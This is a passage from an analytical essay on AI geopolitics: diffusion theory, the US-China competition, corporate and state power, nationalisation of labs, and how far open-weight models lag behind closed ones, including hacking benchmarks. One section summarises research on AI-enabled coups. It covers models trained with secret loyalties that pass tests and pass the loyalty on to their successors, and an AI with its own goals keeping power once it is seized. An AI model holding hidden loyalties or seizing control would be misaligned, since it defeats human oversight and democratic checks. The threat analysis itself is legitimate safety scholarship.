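David Kang, one of the reviewers, offers a simpler explanation. Japan had far fewer people than the United States, and its governments avoided economic reform for decades. Ding replies that Japan's challenge to the United States was real, because in the early 1990s its income per person reached about 85 percent of the American level and its economy reached 71 percent. But the two figures can't use the same price measure. A country with about half as many people and 85 percent of the income per person would have an economy about 43 percent as large, so the 71 percent presumably reflects the strong yen of the time. Japan's failure to spread computing can explain why its productivity lagged, but Kang's objection still has some merit, because Japan's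 smaller population alone would have made it hard to overtake the United States.

Daniel Drezner objects that Ding's theory identifies general-purpose technologies only in hindsight. He adds that a process lasting decades gives politicians little to act on, and that Ding says little about who wins and loses from diffusion at home. Identification is less of a problem for AI than for most candidate technologies, since the same model can already write software and answer a patient's questions. The time lag is a bigger problem, because the theory is little help in predicting who will be stronger in three years, the period that worries Amodei.

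Ding's theory also gives no particular support to open weights, because a country can train its engineers on rented closed models. It does not imply that a government should share AI with rivals either. Someone who accepts the theory could still refuse to sell chips to China, on the grounds that fewer chips would slow adoption there as well as invention.

### Cost and organisational change in armed forces

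Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, asked a similar question about armies and navies in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). According to his adoption-capacity theory, which militaries benefit from an innovation depends on how much it costs (financial intensity) and how far an organisation must change to use it (organisational capital). Innovations with civilian uses tend to be cheaper for militaries to adopt because commercial buyers share the development cost. Organisations change more easily if they experiment, define their purpose broadly and have not spent generations building careers around the old way of fighting.

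Britain built the first aircraft carriers during the First World War, but the American and Japanese navies did more to reorganise around them before the Second. A navy needed money for ships, aircraft and trained deck crews, and admirals who would stop treating the battleship as the centre of the fleet. Few countries managed both, so those that did kept their advantage for a long time. When an innovation is cheap but requires major organisational change, Horowitz expects the advantage to move towards younger and more flexible organisations, including some that are much poorer.

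Many military uses of AI seem to belong in this cheap but disruptive group. An army can rent or download a model rather than train one, and the drones that carry simpler AI systems are often commercial products. It is harder for an army to change how it chooses targets, buys equipment and decides when to trust AI-written reports. On this theory, the Pentagon's huge request for autonomous weapons shows that the United States can pay for them, but is little guide to whether its services will reorganise. China can pay too, but its armed forces have not fought a major war since 1979, so they have had few chances to learn which changes work.

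### The United States, China and the middle powers

Ding judged the United States better placed than China to spread AI through its economy. China does well on research spending, scientific papers and patents, but he found that it persistently lags in software engineering skills and in businesses' use of computing. He puts China's economy at about 65 percent the size of America's and says the productivity gap is wider. The experts RAND consulted in 2023 reached the opposite conclusion about China's ability to build existing technology into its workplaces and weapons. They may disagree partly because they had different kinds of adoption in mind, since a state can order its factories and army to install a system more easily than it can supply every small firm with a good engineer.

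*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) cites a worldwide Deloitte survey from 2026 in which almost a quarter of companies already using AI said they made at least moderate use of agents, meaning systems that act on their own. Only one in five had a mature way of governing them. Because the survey left out companies that don't use AI, the share of all companies using agents to that extent must be lower. Like the small number of American federal agencies with AI contracts, this low rate of use suggests that adoption trailed well behind access, even in rich economies.

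China has a clearer lead in supplying open models. The Tony Blair Institute reported in February 2026 that Chinese models accounted for roughly 50 to 60 percent of new open-model adoption and American ones for 25 to 30 percent. These shares measure which models developers choose, not how productively anyone uses them, so they don't show that Chinese firms have adopted AI faster.

The institute's conclusion for middle powers is close to Ding's. It expects most of AI's value to come from adapting models and building them into existing industries, and it advises governments against training national models from scratch, because these soon fall behind. It recommends spending on skills, shared data, tools and public purchasing instead. But relying on foreign open models is also risky, because a country that adopts one may become tied to the supplier's chips, cloud services and technical standards.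 Huawei, for example, has sold DeepSeek as part of its cloud service in South Africa.

The institute's leading example is Ukraine, whose acting minister of digital transformation, Oleksandr Bornyakov, contributed a foreword. He writes that the country rose from 102nd to fifth in the world for digital government services, and that its state app has over 23 million users. Ukraine is adapting Google's Gemma into a national language model, and it runs a programme called Brave1 that connects the army with technology firms. Bornyakov has reason to describe his own work favourably, and much of what he lists is ordinary digital government rather than AI. The example still fits both theories, because Ukraine invented none of the underlying models but already had the software and was used to working with private engineers, and the war gave its army an urgent reason to change.

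Other governments may find this hard to copy. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* (2026), a memo by Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance and the Carnegie Endowment, finds that many national AI projects lack clear funding or technical expertise. It also raises the question of which tasks need frontier AI and which need only "good enough" AI. A tax office can sort letters with last year's model, but a cyber defence agency may need a newer one. If open models stay competitive, most countries can get what they need without asking anyone's permission. If the leading laboratories widen their lead, countries will need guaranteed access to American models. The memo describes doubts abroad about American guarantees, which grew after Washington blocked access to Anthropic's Fable model. Foreign observers took the block as evidence of an American "kill switch".

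### A race without a finish line

If adoption matters this much, the usual picture of a race between the United States and China is misleading. In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), an article for the website Lawfare, the law professors Arbel and Tokson argue that this picture is wrong in more basic ways. Unlike the race to the Moon, military competition in AI has no end point, because each side keeps adding capabilities. A temporary lead could become permanent only if the country ahead used it to conquer or disable its rival, and Arbel and Tokson think politicians who talk of winning should say openly whether they mean that.

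They also argue that racing ahead helps followers. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it kept its methods secret, but the release showed that letting a model work through a problem at length could produce much better answers. Competitors then knew where to focus, and DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. OpenAI had paid for the research that showed what worked, and had shifted competition from chips, where America was strong, towards algorithms, where Chinese researchers could compete.

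The example shows that followers can learn from a leader with little effort, but it doesn't show that the leader would have been better off going slowly. DeepSeek might have found the method anyway, and if a follower takes four months to copy each advance, a leader that advances faster gets further ahead in that time. Arbel and Tokson admit that some technologies don't spread easily. The machines that print the most advanced chips and the design of stealth aircraft have stayed in a few hands for decades, because they depend on factories and on skills that nobody can learn from a paper. This exception supports controlling chips rather than models.

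Arbel and Tokson accept that being ahead has some value, even in a race without a finish line. They compare a lead in AI to a lead in any other important industry, which governments pursue while still regulating for safety. They want the United States to compete on reliability as well as raw capability.

Jackson, a researcher at RAND, borrows Ding's distinction between a sprint to advanced AI and a marathon of adoption. He argues that the marathon's winner will be whoever accumulates the most benefit after subtracting the harm from accidents and misuse. In an invented example, two countries each gain 100 a year from AI, but the leader loses 40 a year to such harm, while a country that starts two years later loses only 10. Six years after the leader starts, both have accumulated 360, and from then on the latecomer is ahead. Resilience to accidents and misuse could therefore be a source of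 national advantage as well as a safety measure.

### If the leader's models improve themselves

The calculation assumes that the leader's gains stay at 100 a year. If its models speed up the research that produces the next models, its gains grow each year, and the latecomer may never catch up. This is the most serious challenge to the argument from adoption. Ding's theory depends on training large numbers of engineers over decades, and models that improve themselves might advance faster than engineers can be trained, or even do their work. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, two of his reviewers, raise this possibility when they ask whether AI, unlike earlier technologies, could drive its own diffusion.

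Arbel and Tokson answer that self-improvement gives a lasting lead only if its returns keep compounding. They expect diminishing returns instead, with electricity, hardware and industrial capacity as the eventual limits, and China is strong in some of these. A follower would then catch up once its own systems began to improve themselves. But even a temporary lead could matter if the leader used it to interfere with its rivals before they reached that stage.

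Kapoor and colleagues doubt that such a burst is close. They see rapid progress on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and much weaker results on open-ended work. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers. This is evidence against fully automated science for now, but a developer can speed up without full automation. Much of the work of improving a model is making code run faster or raising test scores, and a computer can check both.

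Even if AI improved itself rapidly, factories, hospitals and armies would still have to reorganise to use it, so the pace of adoption would continue to limit how fast a country grew richer. It would limit narrow uses of AI less. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker can do harm without slow organisational change. The same is true of a government that gives its best model to a few hundred specialists in cyberwarfare or weapons design, just as the United States could use an atomic bomb without first spreading nuclear physics through its economy.

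## The case that AI companies have become powers in their own right

A laboratory's staff can use its new frontier model first, and they decide who else may use it and on what terms. People who see company power as the main problem in AI argue that these decisions now affect whole countries, although those who make them answer to shareholders or, in some cases, to almost nobody.

### Sovereignty over digital space

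The political scientist Ian Bremmer, who founded the consultancy Eurasia Group, made the best-known version of this argument in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. He wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that states had been the main actors in world affairs for nearly 400 years and that a handful of technology companies had begun to rival them. GZERO Media's *What is a technopolar world?* explains his term "technopolar", which describes a world where power comes from controlling data, servers and algorithms rather than territory or armies.

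Bremmer's main evidence was the aftermath of the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?* recounts how Facebook, Twitter and several payment and shopping services removed Donald Trump, and how Amazon, Apple and Google dropped Parler, a social network that the rioters had used. No government told them to. Bremmer overstates the contrast when he says that Congress was powerless to respond, since the House of Representatives impeached Trump a week later. But the companies acted faster, and their decisions took effect at once.

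Sovereignty normally means final authority over a territory, backed by force. Bremmer uses the word more narrowly, to mean that the companies built the digital world and write and enforce its rules, while a growing share of economic and political life takes place there. He thinks this sets them apart from earlier corporate giants such as the East India Company and Exxon, which worked in physical space and through governments. The East India Company is an awkward example because it ruled much of India with its own army, making it the closest precedent for a company acting as a state. Britain took that power back in 1858 by taking over the company's territories.

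Bremmer sorted the companies by what they wanted. Globalists wanted governments to leave them alone, nationalists served their home state, and techno-utopians had charismatic founders who hoped to replace the nation-state. By the time he wrote *The Technopolar Paradox* (2025), he thought company power and state power were merging. In *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*, he explains that trade restrictions had hurt globalists such as Apple, while companies close to Washington, such as Microsoft and Palantir, were thriving. Some techno-utopians were now trying to capture the state rather than escape it. Elon Musk spent nearly $300 million to help Trump win the 2024 election, then received sweeping authority over federal agencies while keeping control of his companies.

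The Musk example soon weakened, because he left the government about two weeks after the essay appeared and then fell out with Trump in public. This suggests that his authority depended on the president rather than being his own. Bremmer's firm has since paid more attention to the state's role in its merger with the companies. Axios' *Ian Bremmer* (2026) lists "state capitalism with American characteristics", under the most interventionist administration since the 1930s, among the firm's top risks for 2026. In *Why AI needs a global referee*, Bremmer says that neither the companies nor the American government can govern AI alone, partly because start-ups everywhere already use Chinese models. The thesis began as a claim that companies were displacing states and has become a warning about what the two might do together.

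### What company power consists of

To show how large these companies are, writers often compare them with countries, but it is misleading to compare a company's market value with a country's annual economic output. Market value is the price of all the profits that investors expect a company to make in future, and the company cannot spend it, while output is what a country produces in one year. *The table Carney wants a seat at?* (Newman, 2026) makes this comparison when it notes that Nvidia's market value falls between the annual output of Germany and that of Japan.

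Research budgets are a better guide to the companies' power. Segal quotes OpenAI researchers who think private spending on advanced AI may now exceed the military research budget of nearly every country. The United States is an exception. According to *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026), Congress oversees about $200 billion of research and development, roughly ten times what OpenAI spent on research in 2025. Most other states could not match the companies' spending.

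Knowledge may matter more than money. Officials can't write a sensible rule about a model without knowing what it can do, and Segal warns that a breakthrough could surprise them because the laboratories understand the technology better. Pavel and colleagues attribute this gap in understanding to slow policymaking and to salaries that governments can't match. A company that runs a closed model also learns what its customers are doing with it, and has this information before the intelligence agencies that would want it. Newman cites a September 2026 report in which Anthropic described stopping an Iranian plot to use Claude to target American warships, and identifying a user in China who had worked on an undersea weapons system with Claude.

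A company can also deny people its service. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Musk's company SpaceX sent thousands of terminals for its Starlink satellite network and kept the country online. Months later, Ukraine asked SpaceX to extend coverage to Russian-occupied Crimea for an attack on Russian naval forces with submarine drones. Musk refused because he feared escalation, and the Pentagon could not change his mind. Ukraine had no other satellite network it could use. Most customers of an AI model can switch to a competitor, so an AI company has this kind of power only when its model is much better than the alternatives or when a customer has built its systems around it.

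Companies also set standards by acting before governments do. Anthropic judged that its Mythos model was too good at finding software flaws to release to the public, and gave it only to selected technology companies and organisations that maintain critical software. OpenAI has a list of capabilities that trigger stricter controls. The companies were applying these rules to dangerous models at a time when Congress had passed none. But The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* points out that a company that calls its product too dangerous for ordinary sale has accepted the main premise of state control. A company that sets such a standard may therefore lose some of its independence.

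This power is more worrying when one person holds it. A board can dismiss an ordinary chief executive, but a founder with special voting shares may be very hard to remove. Musk's decision about Crimea affected a war between two states, yet he held no public office and did not need a vote. Governments can reduce this sort of dependence with a contract if the owner is willing to sell. Musk was willing, and the Pentagon later signed a contract with SpaceX for service in Ukraine, so that Ukraine no longer relied entirely on his goodwill.

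### How a few people could use AI to seize power

Musk could refuse to help an army but had no power to command one. A more worrying version of the argument is that advanced AI could let a company, an official or a single person take control of a state.

Anyone who seizes power today needs many people to cooperate. Soldiers have to follow orders, officials have to keep the state running, and any of them may refuse. In August 1991, a group of Soviet officials tried to take over in Moscow and failed, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. Large plots are also harder to keep secret. If each recruit has a 1 percent chance of exposing the plot, independently of the others, a plot that needs 500 people has a 0.7 percent chance of staying secret, while one that needs five has a 95 percent chance. Real conspirators reduce the risk by choosing recruits they trust and frightening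 them into silence, but the larger plot is still much more likely to be exposed.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that AI could remove this protection even in established democracies, by doing the work of the people who might have refused. They describe three ways it could happen:

- A head of state or a general could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that openly obey one person. No one would be left in the chain of command to reject an illegal order.
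- The head of an AI company, or a few of its engineers, could train models with a secret loyalty. The models would behave normally in tests, and armies and ministries would adopt them. If those models then helped to build their successors, they could pass the loyalty on.
- A small group could keep the best models to itself and use them to plan strategy, design weapons, persuade people and break into computers. It would have the equivalent of an enormous expert staff, none of whom could resign or talk to a journalist.

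Their safeguards are meant to restore the need for other people's consent. Developers would train models to refuse to help anyone with a coup, including the developers' own executives. They would audit models for secret loyalties and protect the training process from their own staff. They would share their strongest systems with several independent parties, so that no group had exclusive access. Governments would set principles for their own use of AI, supervise frontier projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier.

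The first two routes require AI that can replace most of an army or a civil service, which no country has yet. The third could come sooner, but it depends on the group staying ahead. If other companies have similar models within a few months, the group must act quickly, and its opponents will soon have comparable help. The danger would be much greater if AI did the research and widened the group's lead. An auditor who finds no hidden loyalty can't be sure that none exists.

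The safeguards also conflict with efforts to prevent criminal misuse. A developer that withholds a model because criminals might misuse it keeps the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues fear. Sharing the model with a legislature, a court's experts and outside evaluators would reduce the risk from exclusive access without giving the model to everyone. Publishing the weights would reduce that risk further, but would also help criminals.

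The plotters might not end up in charge either. In the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argued that plotters would have to trust their AI systems to carry out the takeover, because most people would oppose it and so could not help supervise the systems. An AI system with its own goals could then keep the power. This risk should deter careful plotters, but it also increases the danger to everyone from any who are reckless enough to go ahead.

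The idea has since reached mainstream foreign policy writing. Segal, who runs a programme at the Council on Foreign Relations, wrote in 2026 that laboratories with superintelligence could use cyberattacks, political influence or new weapons to seize power. His warning is conditional, because he treats superintelligence as uncertain. The risk would be rising if armed forces began to replace people with AI from a single supplier, or if companies' internal models moved years ahead of those available to anyone else. It would be falling if outside testers regularly found that a company's models refused unlawful orders from its leaders.

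### Why states may still have the upper hand

Critics of Bremmer reply that states can destroy companies but not vice versa. The Week's *Is Big Tech its own country?*, a response to the 2021 essay, observed that governments can restrict technology companies or break them up, and that Apple had just removed a Koran app at China's request. The political scientist Stephen Walt also argued that nation-states would remain dominant, as Khanna and Srinivasan note in *The Rise of Web3*. They think that asking whether companies or states will win misses the point, because technology is changing what both are.

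Bremmer conceded much of this from the start. Laws create companies, and their servers, money and staff are on some state's territory. AI companies are more exposed to state control than the social networks he first wrote about, because a frontier laboratory needs chips, huge amounts of electricity and permission to build data centres, which it can't quickly replace abroad.

Events in 2026 supported the critics. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over military use of its models, and in June the government gave the company about 90 minutes to withdraw its most advanced commercial product, according to Fareed Zakaria's *AI is too important to govern by grudge*. ECAEF's *The battle for AI sovereignty* calls this pattern regulatory capture in reverse, because the state captures a company whose technology has become critical, whereas companies usually bend a public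 regulator to their interests.

China's government has even more ways to apply pressure. The Cairo Review lists data rules, compulsory registration of models, public purchasing, the allocation of compute and the Communist Party's channels into companies. With these tools, the government can usually get what it wants without seizing anything.

Contracts give the state influence over technology companies, but they also give the companies influence over the state. Chatham House reports that the Pentagon signed contracts worth an estimated $53 billion with large technology companies between 2018 and 2022. A company that depends on such sales has a reason to obey, but an army that depends on the company's software has a reason not to push too hard. Chatham House warns that the two sides may become increasingly dependent on each other.

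Governments have so far shown that they can stop a company from selling a model, but not that they could produce an equally good one without the company's cooperation. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard points to tacit knowledge, the know-how that staff have but nobody has written down. A government can order a laboratory to hand over its weights, but it would still need that know-how to build the next model.

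If a government forced an unwilling laboratory to change course and the laboratory still kept up with its rivals, that would be strong evidence that states are more powerful than AI companies. Bremmer's original thesis would gain support if a company refused a lawful national security demand and the government gave way because it could not manage without the company's model. A company's victory in court would be much weaker evidence, because the company would be relying on the state's own courts and laws.

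### Should governments take over the laboratories?

A government that needs the companies but doesn't trust them may try to direct them. The Cairo Review describes nationalisation as a range of measures that settle who keeps a model, who may release it and who has the final say over its use, with seizing a company the most extreme. A co-author of *Soft Nationalization* commented that owning frontier AI is not the same as controlling it. A government would probably begin by demanding information, such as test results and the location of large compute clusters. It might then require companies to get its permission for some releases or users, and later bring laboratories into classified work and give them priority for chips and power.

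In 2023, President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to make AI developers share safety test results. In June 2026, the Cairo Review considered a formal government takeover unlikely without a crisis. It named four things that could change this: a model with clearly dangerous abilities, a major advance that officials discover too late, military dependence on a company's models, or a Chinese breakthrough. Politicians have started to discuss a takeover. A draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization", and Trump has shown interest in government stakes in the laboratories, like the one his administration took in the chipmaker Intel.

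The security argument for public control is that people whom voters can remove should make the decisions about weapons, surveillance and national defence. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, make an economic argument instead. They think investors may conclude that OpenAI and Anthropic will never make lasting profits, because frontier models are expensive to train, lose their value within months and compete with free ones. If that happens, they want Congress to turn the research teams into national laboratories and run the data centres like public water or electricity utilities. The public could then decide what the models were for, and the companies would no longer duplicate one another's training runs.

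Anthropic's large revenue suggests that customers, at least, had not rejected it, though this does not mean it was profitable. The proposal is also poorly suited to the problem of company power, because it would apply to laboratories that had failed in the market, and the most powerful laboratories are likely to be those that succeed.

There are practical objections too. Schneier and Sanders would bring the highest salaries into line with the civil service and let unhappy employees leave, but a laboratory that did so could lose the people who made it worth taking over. According to the Cairo Review, China avoids outright seizure for this reason, even though it could compel its companies far more easily than the United States could. Tighter American control might also drive away foreign customers. In a column summarised by UMass, the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman argues that the quarrel between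 Washington and Anthropic is already leading some countries to consider building on Chinese open models.

The objection in principle to nationalisation is that it moves concentrated power without breaking it up. Several readers of Schneier and Sanders said they did not trust the current administration, or any government, with such a tool. The work on AI-enabled coups gives a clearer reason for this worry. A president who commands an army must still ask a company for the model, and the head of that company has no army even if its model is the best. Putting the army and the model under one person would remove an existing check, and merging the laboratories would also leave the government with a single supplier.

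Supporters of public control can answer that a state, unlike a company, has elections, courts and a legislature. The strength of that answer depends on how much power those institutions would have over a national laboratory. Public control could leave power less concentrated than it is now if Congress could inspect the models, judges could stop an unlawful use and a second laboratory remained independent. It would concentrate power further if the national laboratory answered only to the president.

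## How far followers are behind the leading models

The case for keeping a lead, spreading capability or restraining the companies that control it depends on whether followers catch up in three months or three years. Most estimates of the lag compare open-weight models with closed ones, because closed models have led the field and anyone can test an open one. Chinese companies make the strongest open models, so the comparison also gives a rough idea of how far China is behind the United States.

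### How to measure a lag

To measure how far an open model is behind, researchers test it and closed models on the same benchmark, a fixed set of scored questions or tasks. They then count the days from when a closed model first scored as well to the open model's release. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses this method and puts DeepSeek's R1 at 130 days behind the frontier when it came out in January 2025. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026.

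The lag then grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. By 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, though the model had not changed. Figures from release day therefore show the lag at its lowest, and an average over several months will be higher.

The method also measures the lag in retrospect, as the age of the closed model that the best open model now equals. A government planning its defences would rather know when open models will equal today's best closed model, which nobody can measure until it happens.

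The same lag in months means a larger gap in ability when models are improving faster. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which favours open models, uses data from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The report found that open models were about 4.4 months behind and that the horizon of closed models doubled every 5.5 months. The closed models' horizon was therefore 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, times as long. When the best closed model had a horizon of 12 hours, the best open model had one of about seven hours.

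### General ability

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025 it reported that the best open models had been an average of three months behind the leading models since January 2023. In May 2026 it reported an average gap of four months since January, or eight points on the index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

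The measured lag depends on what counts as catching up. Scores on the index are uncertain. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6, with a margin of error from about 148 to 159. That range includes the scores of both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Epoch AI therefore recalculated the index many times on random samples of the benchmark results, and treated an open model as level with a closed one if the open model came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. This generous rule gave an average lag of four months, compared with six when Epoch AI required the open model's main score to be higher. That two-month difference is larger than the one-month rise in the lag between the two reports, so the rise is weak evidence that open models are losing ground.

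Predictions from a single index can be badly wrong. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin (2026) fitted a straight line to the lags on one popular index, which had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and found that it reached zero on the date in his title. He didn't believe this result, and when he repeated the exercise on 18 separate benchmarks, he found that the average lag had stayed just under five months throughout. On 3 December 2026, Raschka's figure for the lag was 93 days.

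*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against using one set of benchmarks for all models, because each benchmark suits the models of a particular era. Once the leaders score close to full marks on an old test, followers will catch up on it even if they are falling behind on harder tasks.

### Public and private tests

Across 17 benchmarks, open models in 2026 were roughly four to six months behind the leading models on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions testers keep to themselves. Developers can practise on public benchmarks, deliberately or by accident, because the questions are on the internet. On both kinds of benchmark, the lag was shortest around the release of R1 and then grew.

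The most likely explanation is that developers of open models tune them more heavily to public tests, a concern Epoch AI shares. If so, the public figures understate how far behind followers are, and the lag could be even longer on everyday work, which resembles no benchmark.

Private benchmarks may overstate the lag. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies so that the developer never sees the questions, and a badly configured host can lower a model's scores. Some benchmarks were also only partly private, and the leaks mostly favoured closed models. Public and private tests together suggest a lag of between three and ten months, with the higher end more likely for unfamiliar tasks.

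Results on a benchmark that tests reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture also fit that range. *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's running list of findings, reports that the best score rose from 28 to 80 percent in ten months and that open models were about seven months behind.

### Hacking ability

Governments have measured the lag most carefully in cybersecurity, where it gives defenders time to fix software before attackers can download a comparable model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by Britain's AI Security Institute, tested two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

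The study's first part used 70 narrow tasks, each testing one skill, such as finding a flaw in a website or working out what a program does. The easiest 18 suit someone with a technical background and little security experience, and the hardest eight normally need a specialist with more than ten years' practice. Each model had five attempts at every task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

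The second part used simulated computer networks. In one, called "The Last Ones", a model has to carry out a 32-step attack on a company with about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading model for hacking.

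AISI concluded that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. It gives the simulated networks less weight because it has few of them. A model may also stall in them because it loses track of a long plan, even if it has the hacking skill for the next step. The estimate uses closed models released before April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had recorded.

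The followers were cheaper. A run of 100 million tokens on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both solved every time, Opus cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek cost 28 cents. These costs are based on the developers' advertised prices, and closed models of the same ability may also have become cheaper since. But a user who can make 40 attempts for the price of one may not mind a slightly weaker model.

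### The joint test of Kimi K3

Later in July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot released its weights, and CAISI (2026) published the results. One test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser and records how far the model gets towards taking control of the target. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the average score for the leading American models.

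| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Flaws turned into full control, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average step reached in "The Last Ones", out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 was the best open model for hacking at the time, but it was still far behind the leading closed models. In a simulated network attack with no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, it completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so six and seven times. The evaluators concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended companies by itself if somebody gave it a way into the network.

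CAISI calls the results preliminary, and its estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability is based only on ExploitBench. The evaluators also switched off the American models' external safeguards to measure the models' full capability. Paying customers get those models with the safeguards on, so for someone planning an attack, the practical difference was smaller than the one in the table.

Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind the leading models on general benchmarks at release, according to Raschka. One possible reason for its larger lag in hacking, according to The Decoder, is that Moonshot distilled Claude, whose safeguards block the most advanced hacking requests.

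Hacking is not always where followers are weakest. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, a June 2026 model, to be level with a December 2025 model overall but with a February 2026 model in hacking, so its lag was about two months shorter in hacking.

Results for its successor, GLM-5.3, are also mixed. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reported in October 2026 that it was the best open model on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability and matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, point out that it can build complete working attacks without help, as Mythos Preview could when Anthropic announced it five months earlier. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. Also, two models can share an ability without being equally good at it. ChinaTechNews' *Z.ai Unveils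 GLM-5.3, a Revolutionary Open-Source Language Model* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 on one test of finding flaws in code but did worse on others.

A single release can change these figures a lot. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the existing trend in hacking ability. A jump of that size can double the gap between followers and the leader, even if no follower has slowed down.

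### Why capability spreads while the leader stays ahead

Followers can keep gaining abilities without ever overtaking the leaders. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains this with a simple model of training costs. The cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls because chips do more computation per dollar and better algorithms need less computation for the same result. The paper cites research that found AI chips' computation per dollar doubled about every two years, while the computation needed for a given result in image recognition halved every nine months. Together, these trends would divide the cost by about 3.6 each year.

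As costs fall, more people can afford a given level of performance (the access effect), and everyone, including the leader, can get a better model for the same budget (the performance effect).

Suppose the compute needed for a fixed result falls by two-thirds each year, and a leader spends $100 million on a training run. A follower could get the same result for about $33 million a year later, or about $11 million after two years. A company with $11 million could then do what only the leader could do before. But if the leader spends another $100 million at that point, it gets nine times as much effective compute as it did the first time, so the follower is still two years behind.

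In this example, a follower with one-tenth of the leader's budget is always about 2.1 years behind, and one with a hundredth is 4.2 years behind. Real followers are much closer. According to Epoch AI's data, Kimi K2.5 was trained with about one-eleventh of the compute used for GPT-5, yet it came within two points of GPT-5 on the general index less than six months later. If efficiency improved threefold a year, an elevenfold reduction in compute should have taken 2.2 years. Epoch AI marks its compute figure for GPT-5 as speculative, and efficiency may be improving faster than threefold a year. Even so, followers seem to benefit from factors the example leaves out, such as published research and distillation.

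Other factors favour the leader. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million three years later. If the leader in the example also tripled its spending each year, its effective compute would grow 81-fold in two years instead of ninefold. Leaders have also stopped publishing their best methods, so followers have to rediscover them or hire people who know them.

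Pilz and colleagues expect followers to catch up completely only where performance has a ceiling. Software has read handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better model would add little. Where people compete directly, as in share trading or a lawsuit, even a small lead can be very valuable. Hacking may include both kinds of task. Any model above a certain level will be able to break into a small firm's unpatched software, but a well-defended bank has to worry about whichever model is best.

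### Who can run the best open models

The main obstacle to running the largest open models at home is memory, because a computer has to keep all of a model's parameters in memory it can read quickly. Developers can compress each parameter to about half a byte with some loss of quality. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (Park, 2026, *Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities Are Real*), so it takes up about 1,400 gigabytes even when compressed. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters and takes up about 380 gigabytes compressed.

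A powerful home graphics card has around 32 gigabytes of memory. Kimi K3 would take 44 such cards to hold and GLM-5.3 would take 12, not counting memory for the text the model is working on. GLM-5.3 has a "mixture of experts" design, which uses only some of the model's parameters for each token. This makes the model faster, but all of the parameters still have to be in memory.

Smaller models can fit on a home computer. The 31-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4, for example, compresses to about 16 gigabytes. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a home graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. Someone who uses only their own computer may therefore wait up to a year for an ability that data-centre-sized open models gain in three to seven months.

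Most people who want the larger models rent them from hosting companies, just as they would rent a closed model. Fireworks, one such company, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day, according to Cloutier and colleagues, twice what OpenAI's service for software developers handled at the end of March. At AISI's prices, a private person could repeat its network attack with GLM-5.2 for about $46. But people who rent from a hosting company give up some of the privacy that attracts criminals and dissidents to open weights. They can regain much of it by renting a bare server and loading the weights onto it. This costs more and takes more technical work, so a company, a university or an organised gang could manage it more easily than a teenager.

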